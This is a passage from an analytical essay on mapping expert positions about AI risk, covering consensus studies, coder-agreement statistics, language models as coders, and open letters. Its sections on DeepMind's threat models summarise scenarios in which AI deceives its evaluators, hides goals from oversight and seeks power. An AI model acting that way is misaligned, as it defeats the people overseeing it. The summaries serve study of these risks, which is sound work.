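The team calculated the 97% endorsement figure after leaving out two thirds of the abstracts. Among all 11,944, the share that endorse could be anywhere from 32.6% to 99.0%, a range too wide to be very informative.

The team then asked authors to rate their own papers, using the whole paper instead of the abstract. It emailed 8,547 authors, and 1,200 replied. They rated 2,142 eligible papers:

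| Position | Volunteers' ratings of the abstracts | Authors' ratings of the same papers |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 791 (36.9%) | 1,342 (62.7%) |
| Rejects | 12 (0.6%) | 39 (1.8%) |
| No position or undecided | 1,339 (62.5%) | 761 (35.5%) |

Many papers had seemed silent because the volunteers read only the abstracts. When the authors rated their own papers, they recorded more endorsements and more rejections. Among papers with a position, 97.2% endorsed the consensus by the authors' ratings, compared with 98.5% by the volunteers' ratings of the same papers. The papers that had seemed silent therefore contained slightly more dissent than the others, but far too little to threaten the consensus.

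This is good evidence that leaving out silent papers did little harm, although only 14% of the authors replied. Leaving out silent researchers may do more harm in AI safety, because some of them are privately worried and others find the topic uninteresting.

### Tol's criticism and the reply

The economist Richard Tol argued in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014) that the data could not support the 97%. He found that searching for "climate change" without "global" returned about four times as many papers. The sample was therefore unrepresentative, though he couldn't tell which way this biased the result. Twelve of the volunteers had also rated an average of 1,922 abstracts each, and he suspected that they got tired.

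Tol estimated that 6.7% of the final ratings were still wrong. He assumed that correcting them would shift the ratings in the same way as the team's earlier corrections, which lowered the consensus from 98% to 91%. (His starting figure was 98% because he left out the 40 uncertain abstracts.)

In *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) traced Tol's 91% to a mistake. Tol had applied one average pattern of corrections to every category, which turned about 300 "no position" abstracts into rejections. But the raters had found only 78 rejections in the whole sample, and just 1.8% of their disagreements over "no position" abstracts had ended in a rejection rating. When the team used the corrections that raters had actually made in each category, the consensus stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 97.1%. They restated the result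 as 97%, plus or minus 1%.

The reply is convincing on this point, and Tol had written that he had very little reason to doubt the consensus. His mistake would be easy to repeat in a position map with many empty cells. If coders wrongly record even a few percent of a large silent group as rejections, the false rejections can outnumber the real ones.

Another of Tol's objections deserves more weight, and the reply doesn't address it. Many of the papers were about the effects of climate change or policy, and the raters coded some of these as implicit endorsements. Tol argued that a paper on carbon taxes isn't evidence that humans cause warming, because its author is an expert on tax. Among papers on methods and past climates, he found endorsement of 92.8% and 94.4%.

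This objection is fair if every endorsement is treated as an expert judgement about causes. It matters less for a map that only records what people believe, since the tax expert presumably does believe that humans cause warming. About three quarters of the endorsements were implicit, but among the 1,010 abstracts with an explicit position, 97.6% still endorsed the claim. If a position map marks each position as explicit or implicit, readers can likewise check whether a result depends on the implicit ones.

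The wording of the claim made more difference. Skeptical Science, the website whose contributors carried out the study, reports that only 75 abstracts explicitly addressed whether humans cause most of the warming, and 65 of them (87%) said that they do. A chart in the team's reply gives slightly different counts, 64 out of 73 (88%). Among papers rated by their own authors, 228 of 237 (96%) endorsed the stricter claim. The 97% figure is probably close to the truth for "humans cause most of the warming", but few of the abstracts behind it quantify the human share.

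### Measuring whether coders agree

Two people should code the same cells separately before they discuss them. If they often differ, the rules are probably unclear. The share of cells on which they match makes the rules look better than they are, however, because coders sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cells on which the coders match, and pₑ is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each of them uses each code. Suppose each coder marks half the cells "accepts" and half "rejects". By chance, both would choose "accepts" in 25% of cells and "rejects" in another 25%, so pₑ is 50%. If they actually match on 80%:

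κ = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A large share of empty cells can lower kappa considerably. If each coder marks 80% of cells "not stated" and 20% "accepts", they would match on 68% of cells by chance, so an actual match on 80% gives a kappa of only 0.375.

Kappa tests the coding rules only when both coders read the same text. When they read different texts, even careful coders can get a low kappa. The volunteers' ratings matched the authors' own on only 37% of papers, and Tol calculated a kappa of 0.10 and concluded that the data had failed their validation test. But the volunteers had read abstracts and the authors were rating whole papers, so many of the mismatches may reflect what the abstracts left out.

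Krippendorff's alpha is the better measure when there are more than two coders, some coders skipped cells, or the codes have an order. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Basic kappa treats "accepts" against "accepts with a condition" as just as large a mismatch as "accepts" against "rejects", but alpha can give the smaller difference less weight. "Not stated" has no place in that order, so it makes sense to check first whether coders agree on who took a position, and then use alpha for the position itself.

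Alpha can also be low when coders mostly agree but one code is rare. In one task that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, three coders looked for mentions of commercial issues and matched on 90% of texts, but alpha was only 0.37 because few texts contained any. They warn that in such cases, changing one label in a sample of 100 can shift alpha dramatically. A map should therefore also report the percentage of texts on which coders matched.

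### Language models as coders

Reading everything 20 researchers have published takes far longer than filling in their cells, so mapmakers will want language models to help. The model usually gets the same codebook as a human coder, which defines each code and gives rules for borderline texts, followed by the passage. In *Why They Disagree*, DeepSeek and Claude did each task independently, then GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and made the final decision.

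Nakamura and colleagues tested how well this works on 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three authors and thirteen models applied the same codebooks without discussing difficult cases. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the humans' average was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The models mostly had trouble with texts that the humans also disagreed on.

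After the team rewrote one codebook with explicit rules for mixed cases, agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models improved too. These results support using current models as coders, but the human benchmark was fairly low, and the team acknowledges that trained coders would probably have agreed more.

Specialist material can be harder for language models to code. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) found that models generally could not match human coders on comments about computer security, even where the humans agreed completely. AI safety also has plenty of jargon, so good results on political speeches may not carry over.

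*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) compared general-purpose models with Jev, a specialised decision model. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 confused "favour" with "against" far less often than Jev did, but the gap was much smaller for errors involving "neutral". The "neutral" label also combined people with no clear view, texts that only reported information and texts on other subjects. Both the errors and the broad label matter particularly for position maps, which have to keep these three groups apart.

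The other weakness is that models code too much. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), humans audited passages that a model had coded as meeting a criterion and found a recurring error, where the passage discussed the criterion without using it. A model that makes this mistake could easily record a researcher as accepting a threat model that they were only describing.

### Results that change with the model or prompt

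Small coding errors can also change a study's conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published studies. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. With the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. A researcher could make a nonexistent difference look significant in 94.4% of cases, and reverse a real one in 68.3%, by picking a convenient model and prompt.

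The models were of GPT-4o's generation, so current ones would probably do better. But a model can assign most of the same labels as people do and still lead to a wrong conclusion if its errors are concentrated in one group. For example, if it detects blunt disagreement from campaigners but misses drily worded disagreement from academics, the map will show too little dissent among academics.

Changing the model seems to matter more than rewording the prompt. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) used language models to score how strongly nearly 18,000 physics papers supported nine rival explanations of superconductivity. In a test on 50 papers, the overall pattern held across different prompts and settings, and the largest disagreements came from switching models. A position map also needs a score for papers that argue against a view, which the study's scale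 lacked because it ran from 0 for "not relevant" to 5 for "fully supportive".

Using models from several developers is therefore better than running one model repeatedly. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), running one model five times raised its agreement with human reviewers only slightly, to 89.2%, and spreading the runs across different models worked better. The mapmaker should choose the models and prompt before seeing any totals, and publish both.

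Agreement between models does not prove that they are right. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human coder on a particular task, and recommends testing each task separately. The test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human coders. If they all misread "loss of control" in the same way, the cells will be wrong despite high agreement.

A map of twenty people's positions on ten claims has only 200 cells, so one person can check every recorded position against its source, and a second can code a sample without seeing the model's answers. The checkers should also search the sources again for some of the "not stated" cells, because models have trouble with neutral texts and a missed statement leaves no quotation to check.

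### Invented and misattributed quotations

A language model shouldn't supply quotations from memory. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Berman, Chang and colleagues gave 11 models quotations and asked who wrote them. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet named the right author only about 21 to 27% of the time. Accuracy rose with the author's fame and was highest for white men, so a map made from a model's memory would have errors mostly about less famous researchers.

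Including the source in the prompt greatly reduces attribution errors but doesn't eliminate them. When the prompt gave the author's name but asked only for the quotation's context, GPT-5.1 still omitted or misstated the author in about 4 to 12% of cases, depending on the group.

Models that work from a supplied text seem to invent little. Two people checked 200 of the arguments in *Why They Disagree* and found no invented content, and neither had any reservations about 196 of them. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) traced a model's quotations back to the original interviews, whereas an earlier study had reported fabricated ones. The model shortened one quotation with an ellipsis. This was harmless there, but in a position map the missing words could be the condition that separates "accepts" from "accepts with a condition".

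For every code, the model should return an exact, unshortened quotation and its location, so that a text search can confirm that the words are in the source. A person still has to confirm who was speaking, because in an interview transcript the sentence that best matches a claim may well be the interviewer's.

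## Agreement on a claim and agreement on the reasons for it

Two researchers can accept the same claim and draw opposite conclusions from it, and a table cell that records only "accepts" hides the difference. Members of DeepMind's alignment team encountered this problem in 2022, when they discussed "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's list of 43 arguments for expecting AGI to kill everyone by default. Eight of them rated the arguments on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". Victoria Krakovna, who ran the exercise, published the results that August as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022).

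### DeepMind's ratings of 43 arguments

| Result | Arguments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over; human flaws make it hard to contain an AI |
| Most disagreement | 4 | Somebody has to perform a "pivotal act"; nobody has a plan |
| Most divided | 16 | The world can't just decide not to build AGI; an AI's abilities carry over to new situations further than its alignment does |

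The other 14 arguments didn't fit any of these groups. A "pivotal act" is a large task that stops anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. The team agreed that the period of acute danger has to end, but didn't think a small group would have to end it with one sudden, unilateral action.

Team members often accepted an argument of Yudkowsky's as worded but rejected what he took it to show about the danger, so the nine arguments in the first row, taken alone, make the team look closer to him than it is. One of these arguments concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Yudkowsky argues that discovering that a medium-strength system is planning to kill people would not enable anyone to build a stronger system that isn't. Four team members commented that they mostly agreed. One of them added that such a discovery would "massively" change humanity's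 position, because it would transform the debate about existential risk. Another hoped to use interpretability during training to prevent such a system from arising.

Many answers of this kind fell in the middle of the scale. "Mostly agree" could mean mild agreement with the whole argument, or full agreement with a statement that the respondent thought did little to increase the risk. The team concluded that it should have collected two scores, one for the statement and one for its implications for risk. In a later review, Krakovna expected the team's views to be much the same, or to have shifted slightly towards disagreement, but she had not repeated the survey. She had hoped other groups would run it, but it seemed none had.

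The same pattern appears in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, where an outsider, the LessWrong writer lc, went through the same list four years later. Although lc agreed with most of the 43 points, lc came away with a much more negative view of Yudkowsky's case. For example, lc accepted that a highly intelligent system operates in very different conditions from a less intelligent one, but thought Yudkowsky was using this truism to support a false conclusion. Developers only have to get from each model to the next, lc argued, so the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4.

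A commenter replied that lc had misread the point and that it only spelled out a basic assumption. If so, lc had rejected an implication that Yudkowsky never intended. Collecting two scores therefore works only if the mapmaker states the implication as a separate claim, such as "methods that keep today's models safe will fail on much more capable ones". Otherwise each respondent supplies a different implication, and the second score is no easier to interpret than the first.

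### Eleven claims shared by opponents

The joint essay in Asterisk grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where Carlini, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The essay sets out 11 shared claims and, for most of them, also explains where the two sides still differ.

| Shared claim | What the *AI 2027* authors add | What Narayanan and Kapoor add |
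|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | It may stop being normal somewhat before then | Its effects will be gradual, like those of electricity |
| 2. Strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal | It will more likely than not arrive by then | Its arrival would mean that their view had failed |
| 3. AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | Some benchmarks show how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't mean that AI can replace workers |
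| 4. AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Such failures will probably be gone within ten years | They will probably last much longer |
| 5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | It will soon matter more than any technology before it | It will follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved | Strong AGI makes a solution essential, because other controls will fail | Other controls will help to manage AI |
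| 7. Today's AI must not control critical systems | Handing over control may make sense once somebody has rigorously shown that an AI is safe | Nothing |
| 8. Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial | Nothing | Nothing |
| 9. Governments must build the capacity to follow AI | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing | Nothing |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad | AI that improves itself could cause one | Outside bottlenecks would probably prevent one |

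The fourth claim is the clearest case of agreement for opposite reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years, so they could move their forecast decades earlier and still accept the claim. Kokotajlo, whose median was 2030, could come to reject it after a revision of only a year and a half, about the size of the one he made in early 2026.

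On the sixth claim, the two sides' different reasons affect how they would spend money. Both want more alignment research and more safeguards that work without it. If a government could afford only one, *AI 2027* gives a strong reason to choose alignment research, because it predicts that the safeguards would fail against superhuman systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would have much less reason to make that choice.

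There is also a disagreement behind the tenth claim, though the essay doesn't mention it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point to about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating who will commit a crime. Most still use decades-old statistical techniques, partly because newer methods are harder to test for safety. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious institutions, set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Both sides can welcome the spread of AI while disagreeing about whether regulators have years or decades to prepare for it.

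### Agreement on a lower bound

"At least as big a deal as the internet" is a lower bound, so people can all accept it even if their estimates differ widely. Suppose three people think AI will eventually be 1, 3 and 50 times as important as the internet. All three accept "at least 1", but only one accepts "at least 50". Unanimous agreement shows only that the lowest estimate meets the bound, and the others may be much higher. The same applies to the claim that the chance of extinction is above 1%, which Hinton and Hubinger both accept and Shlegeris probably does.

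A lower bound can still be enough to act on. A government that would hire technical experts for a technology as important as the internet doesn't need to know whether AI will be 50 times more important, but it would need to know that before giving itself emergency powers over data centres. A mapmaker can help by adding a second column with a higher threshold, such as "AI will matter more than any earlier technology". Narayanan and Kapoor would probably disagree with *AI 2027* on that claim, since the essay says the two sides disagree about the upper bound.

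### When most people accept the premises and reject the conclusion

Splitting an argument into premises creates a different problem, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe a court that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of the judges can accept each premise while a majority also finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that reasons together.

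It works the same way with three invented researchers, all of whom think the conclusion is true if both premises are true and false otherwise:

| | Companies will build superintelligence by 2040 | Nobody will know how to control it by then | People will lose control of superintelligence by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Researcher B | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
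| Researcher C | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Total | 2 of 3 accept | 2 of 3 accept | 1 of 3 accepts |

Each of the three researchers holds consistent views, but the majority views taken together are inconsistent. A journalist who saw only the first two totals might reasonably write that most experts expect people to lose control of superintelligence, when most don't.

Majorities can even accept every premise of an argument whose conclusion nobody accepts. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of the three accept that the danger is serious, two that the device would work, and two that they can afford the loss. But each worker rejects one premise, so nobody votes to give up the pay rise. If six people each rejected a different one of six premises, each premise would have 83% support, but nobody would accept the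 conclusion.

If the share of people who accept each of *k* premises is p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ, the share who accept all of them is

at least p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ − (k − 1), or zero if that is negative,

and at most the smallest of the individual shares. If 80% accept each of two premises, between 60% and 80% accept both.

This limits what anyone can learn from DeepMind's ratings. To keep them anonymous, Krakovna sorted each row from "agree" to "disagree", so a column doesn't correspond to a person. If six of the eight agreed with each of two arguments, between four and six agreed with both. If six agreed with each of four arguments, it's possible that nobody agreed with all four. The spreadsheet she later offered to other groups has a column for each person, so it would show how many people agreed with any combination of arguments.

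List and Pettit also proved that any voting rule that can handle every combination of consistent individual views, and that treats all people alike and all propositions alike, will sometimes produce a group view that is incomplete or contradicts itself. A court still has to issue a verdict, so it must choose between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion. Because a position map doesn't require a group verdict, it can keep the individual rows visible, take each person's position on the conclusion from their own statements, and count how many people accept the whole argument.

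List and Pettit deal only with yes-or-no judgements. Probabilities allow even one person to think every premise likely and the conclusion unlikely. Joseph Carlsmith's threat model, as Kenton and colleagues summarise it, breaks the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six claims, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. He gave the first claim, that building highly capable, planning AI will become possible and affordable, a probability of 65%. All six together came to about 5%. Someone who gave each of the six claims 80% would arrive at

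0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

and could consistently accept all six while thinking the catastrophe itself unlikely. One criticism of this method is that it may push the total down, since people are reluctant to give any single step a probability close to 100%. Carlsmith also treated his 5% as a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe in ways that don't fit his six steps.

### When everyone accepts the conclusion and no reason has a majority

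The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Five invented researchers all accept the claim "AI companies should slow down", each for a reason that the other four reject:

| | Reason | What should slow down | What would end their support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | People could lose control of AI | Training of more capable models | A reliable way to align them |
| Researcher B | Terrorists could use AI to design viruses | Release of models with strong biological skills | Safeguards that terrorists can't get around |
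| Researcher C | A few companies will gain too much power | Growth of the largest companies | Laws that limit their power |
| Researcher D | Workers will lose jobs faster than they find new ones | Use of AI in workplaces | Evidence that new jobs appear quickly enough |
| Researcher E | Countries could go to war over AI | Military AI projects | A treaty with inspections |

The claim has 100% support, and each reason has 20%. If the group voted on the reasons one by one, it would reject all five and have no case for a measure that every member wants. List and Pettit point out that their dilemma also arises in cases like this, where any one of several premises is enough to support the conclusion.

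Here, four of the five experts reject each argument for slowing down, which is a good reason to doubt all five arguments. If each researcher had instead studied one danger and had no opinion about the others, it would make sense to take the five separate reasons as especially strong evidence that slowing down is right. A map can distinguish these cases only if it records the reasons and keeps "rejects this reason" separate from "never mentioned it".

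The second column of the table also matters because Researcher D might accept companies training stronger models as long as employers adopt them slowly, while Researcher A might want the reverse. If a bill specifies exactly what should slow down, several of the five may oppose it.

### Incompletely theorized agreement and overlapping consensus

Agreement of this kind is common in law, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks it often serves a society well. In a 1994 lecture, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he calls it an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest explanation for it, but not on any deeper theory. For example, people can all want to protect endangered species, whether because they feel a duty towards nature, value stable ecosystems or think an obscure plant might one day provide a medicine. Judges have to decide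 many cases quickly alongside colleagues whose basic values they don't share, so it helps that they rarely need to agree on those values first.

Sunstein also describes the reverse case, in which people agree on a principle but not on how to apply it. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. Legislators have often managed to set up regulatory agencies only by requiring something vague, such as a "margin of safety", and leaving others to define it. "AI companies should act responsibly" would produce this type of agreement. "AI companies must let independent auditors test their models" comes closer to the kind Sunstein favours, because supporters with different theories could still tell whether a company had complied.

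A related and better-known idea is the philosopher John Rawls's overlapping consensus. Rawls asked how a free society could be stable when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral views. He answered that they could all endorse the same basic political principles, each for reasons from their own outlook. According to Sunstein, Rawls was more interested in people who agree on abstractions but disagree about particulars, whereas Sunstein studies the reverse.

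Rawls also distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. People in an overlapping consensus would keep to the shared principles even if their side grew stronger. The distinction is useful for a position map because a company that supports a slowdown while behind its rivals may stop supporting it once it takes the lead.

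*Bridging the Gap* (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, proposing an incompletely theorized agreement between researchers who focus on near-term harms and those who worry more about the long term. The two groups could work together on selected policies without first settling which harms matter more.

It is reasonable to set aside disagreement about reasons when choosing a policy. In the Asterisk essay, both sides support independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. A legislator drafting such a law needs to know that both sides would back the same measure, and their disagreement over whether to expect superintelligence within a decade matters little. Requiring a shared theory first could prevent any action. But the shared conclusion has to be specific, and the law has to be one that its supporters won't want to rewrite as soon as circumstances change.

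Shared conclusions are much less useful for predicting how people will react to new evidence. If someone found a reliable way to align AI, Researcher A would leave the invented group and the other four would stay. Varied reasons make the group's support sturdier in one respect, because no single discovery would remove all of it.

In his introduction to an interview with Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, Wiblin says that most people who work on AI safety think AI systems will probably end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless people make a massive effort to prevent it. Shah sees no compelling argument that this happens by default, but he thinks the arguments make it plausible enough to justify a significant amount of work. A map would show Shah and those colleagues agreeing that alignment research deserves a lot of effort. If new experiments persuaded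 everyone that the chance of catastrophically wrong goals was 20%, Shah's case for the research would still hold, but colleagues whose case depended on that outcome being probable would need a new one.

### One threat model or five

The five threat models that Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind put in the same box show how far alignment researchers share reasons as well as conclusions. All five end with a misaligned system that seeks power, but they rely on different assumptions:

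| Threat model | How AI comes to seek power | An assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | A capable planner with flawed goals seeks power because power helps with most goals | Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use |
| Christiano | Training favours systems that want influence, because pleasing their overseers is at first a good way to get it | Society comes to rely on AI too much to withdraw it |
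| Cotra | A model trained on human feedback learns to look safe while it deceives the people who evaluate it | Companies race each other and take only basic precautions |
| Ngo | A model that understands its own training learns goals that people can no longer detect and correct | Longer tasks make human oversight weaker |
| Shah | A vast search through possible programs finds one that chooses actions by their consequences | Developers reach AGI by something like such a search |

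If companies became far more careful, one of the stated assumptions in Cotra's scenario would no longer hold, but Shah's development model would be unaffected. If governments kept AI out of military command, Christiano's story would become less likely, since it ends with a cascade of failures in systems that people depend on. (The reviewers asked why people wouldn't simply regulate such infrastructure.) So although the team was right that these researchers agree on the outline of the danger, the researchers could still react quite differently to the same news.

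The sorting rule also made models more likely to end up in the same category. In a companion post, the team explained that a failure would count as specification gaming if even one of a huge number of training examples had received bad feedback, and called this the main downside of its definition. Almost every realistic training process would include such an example. The five models may therefore have less in common than their shared label suggests.

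An intern who studied the same literature thought DeepMind's classification of technical causes was inadequate and made a "cheat sheet" with finer distinctions. For example, DeepMind's team had classed a scenario by Michael Cohen and co-authors as specification gaming, but the intern considered it closer to goal misgeneralisation. The intern also added social causes. Most of the threat models assume that society fails to coordinate, most often because of competitive pressure. DeepMind's classification did not capture this agreement because the team had focused on threat models whose main source of risk is technical.

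A question mark in the cheat sheet can mean either that the threat model's author gave no information or that the intern hadn't found any yet. The intern also warned that, as far as they knew, the original authors had not agreed with the results. Still, the two schemes sort much the same documents but produce different shared reasons, so a mapmaker shouldn't present any single scheme as the researchers' own view of what they have in common.

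### Recording reasons and cruxes

It is safer to write each person's reason next to their position, in their own words where possible, and to add a category only afterwards. Four extra fields cover most of what has gone wrong in the examples so far. They are filled in here for the claim "strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029", as things stood in November 2025:

| Field | Kokotajlo | Narayanan and Kapoor |
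|---|---|---|
| Position | Accepts, only barely | Accepts |
| Main reason | 2027 is plausible, but his median is 2030 (stated) | AI needs a feedback loop with the real world, which limits its pace (stated) |
| Position if that reason failed | Rejects, if his median moved to before 2029 (follows directly) | Unclear |
| Possible implication: "governments can ignore strong AGI until then" | Rejects (implied by the policies he supports) | Not stated |
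| Crux | How soon AI can automate AI research (inferred) | Whether AI that improves itself would get past outside bottlenecks (partly stated) |

The third field records whether a person would give up the claim without a given reason. Someone who gives four arguments for a claim may still accept it if one of them fails. The simplest way to find out is to ask, "Would you still accept this claim if you were wrong about that reason?" If nobody has asked, the entry should usually be "unclear".

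The implication field is the second score that DeepMind's team wished it had collected. Narayanan and Kapoor's entry is "not stated" because their support for many safeguards for AI in general doesn't show whether they want governments to prepare for strong AGI in particular.

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on another question. Cruxes are worth recording separately because people often argue about things that would change nobody's mind. This happened in a discussion of the DeepMind team's own threat model, in which an AI deliberately deceives people to gain power. A reader thought catastrophe was more likely to come from systems that deceive people without planning to, because training rewards whatever looks good to human judges. A team member thought deliberate deception was the more likely cause, by perhaps 20 to 1.

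The reader suggested that they might disagree about how intelligent an AI would have to be to wipe out humanity. The team member thought the reader's estimate sounded roughly right and didn't see how it mattered to their disagreement, so it wasn't a crux. The team member said a more relevant question was whether people could hope to notice the danger by analysing the AI and extracting what it knows. They added that they would be most likely to change their mind if they saw evidence that a catastrophe without deliberate deception would still be likely even if people had prevented catastrophes that involve it. A statement like that can go straight into the crux field, since the person has identified both the question and the answer that would matter.

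DeepMind's exercise listed seven cruxes, drawn from the arguments that divided the team most. One was whether AI systems would become useful for alignment research before they became capable of advanced deception. Because the team had phrased the cruxes as questions, Krakovna could return to four of them in her later review. She thought that AI systems' capability for deception had so far developed slightly more slowly than their usefulness, and that language models were surprisingly little inclined to pursue goals by any means available. Both observations made the outlook somewhat better on questions the team had marked as important in advance. But the list describes the team as a whole, and a position map would require knowing which of the eight would change their view, and in which direction.

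Some cruxes can be turned into measurements. In the comments on lc's review, readers argued about Yudkowsky's claim that an AI able to solve the problems people want solved will also easily solve problems they don't want solved. DeepMind's team had largely accepted the claim in 2022. lc thought it had turned out to be wrong, because companies spend billions on training particular skills and models improve at those skills much faster than at others. One commenter replied that companies still can't make a model much better at one job without making it better at the rest. lc eventually suggested asking people at AI companies how much of the gain from training a model on software engineering carries over to other tasks. The answer wouldn't settle the whole argument, but both sides would have to explain it.

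Other cruxes may be resolved too late to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, but by then it might be too late for governments to prepare. A reader of the essay in Asterisk asked both sides what they could observe within two or three years that would change their minds most. The essay had already said that the two sides were working together on measures to distinguish their two futures before either arrives. Until a person has committed to such a measure, the mapmaker should mark the crux field "inferred" or leave it empty, because someone guessing what would change another person's mind will tend to pick what would change their own.

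## What signatures on open letters and consensus reports show

People who sign the same open letter may hold different positions. A signer may accept every sentence, or only the main request, or may just want the public to pay attention. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the March 2023 pause letter, but Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried* that he "disagreed with almost every line".

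### Why short statements attract more people

Each extra claim in a text gives somebody a reason not to sign. Suppose a letter makes ten claims, 90% of researchers accept each one, and their objections are unrelated. The share who accept the whole letter is then

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35%, compared with 90% for a letter that makes only one of the claims. The real drop is probably smaller, because people who reject one claim often reject several others, and because some people sign texts they partly reject, as Vardi did.

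The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is nearly 600 words long. Besides a pause, it calls for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks on AI output and a government moratorium if the labs don't stop voluntarily. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* asked people to endorse a single 22-word sentence, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to TechYes, the organisers kept it short to avoid disagreement among the signers.

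Sam Altman signed the new one-sentence statement, although he had criticized the pause letter for lacking technical nuance. The statement had no more technical nuance than the letter, as Fortune pointed out, but it did not call for a pause.

Total signature counts are much weaker evidence that short texts are popular. The Future of Life Institute's website has shown 31,810 signatures for the pause letter and 134,015 for its 30-word statement on superintelligence from October 2025. But the sentence on extinction, the shortest of the three, became known for hundreds of prominent signers, not for a mass petition. The totals have also changed over time. Struckman and Kupiec put the pause letter at over 50,000 signatures in spring 2023, and the lower figure may result from checks the institute tightened after false names appeared. An earlier count on the *Statement on Superintelligence* page included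 5,000 names from a petition by another group, Ekō.

### Four statements compared

| Text | What signers endorsed | Reasons given in the text | Some of the signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, loss of control | Bengio, Russell, Marcus, Musk |
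| Extinction risk, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | None | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe, and strong public support | None, though an introduction lists fears from economic obsolescence to extinction | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice |
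| Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic is not a safe AI company, and people must reject its attempt to amass power | It races to build AI that it calls dangerous, has weakened its safety pledges and lobbies for rules that suit it | Soares, Tegmark, Marcus, Guillaume Verdon |

The May 2023 sentence doesn't give a probability, a cause or a policy, but later writers have sometimes read more into it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites it in support of a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. But the sentence doesn't mention misalignment, and someone worried only about terrorists using AI to design a virus could have signed it. The paper also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome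 from AI. The survey is better evidence of what AI researchers in general think, though 38% isn't a majority.

The sentence is still useful for mapping positions. By signing it, the heads of three leading AI companies publicly accepted that extinction was a risk worth acting on. It also has signers from Chinese institutions, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom a search of English-language podcasts might well miss.

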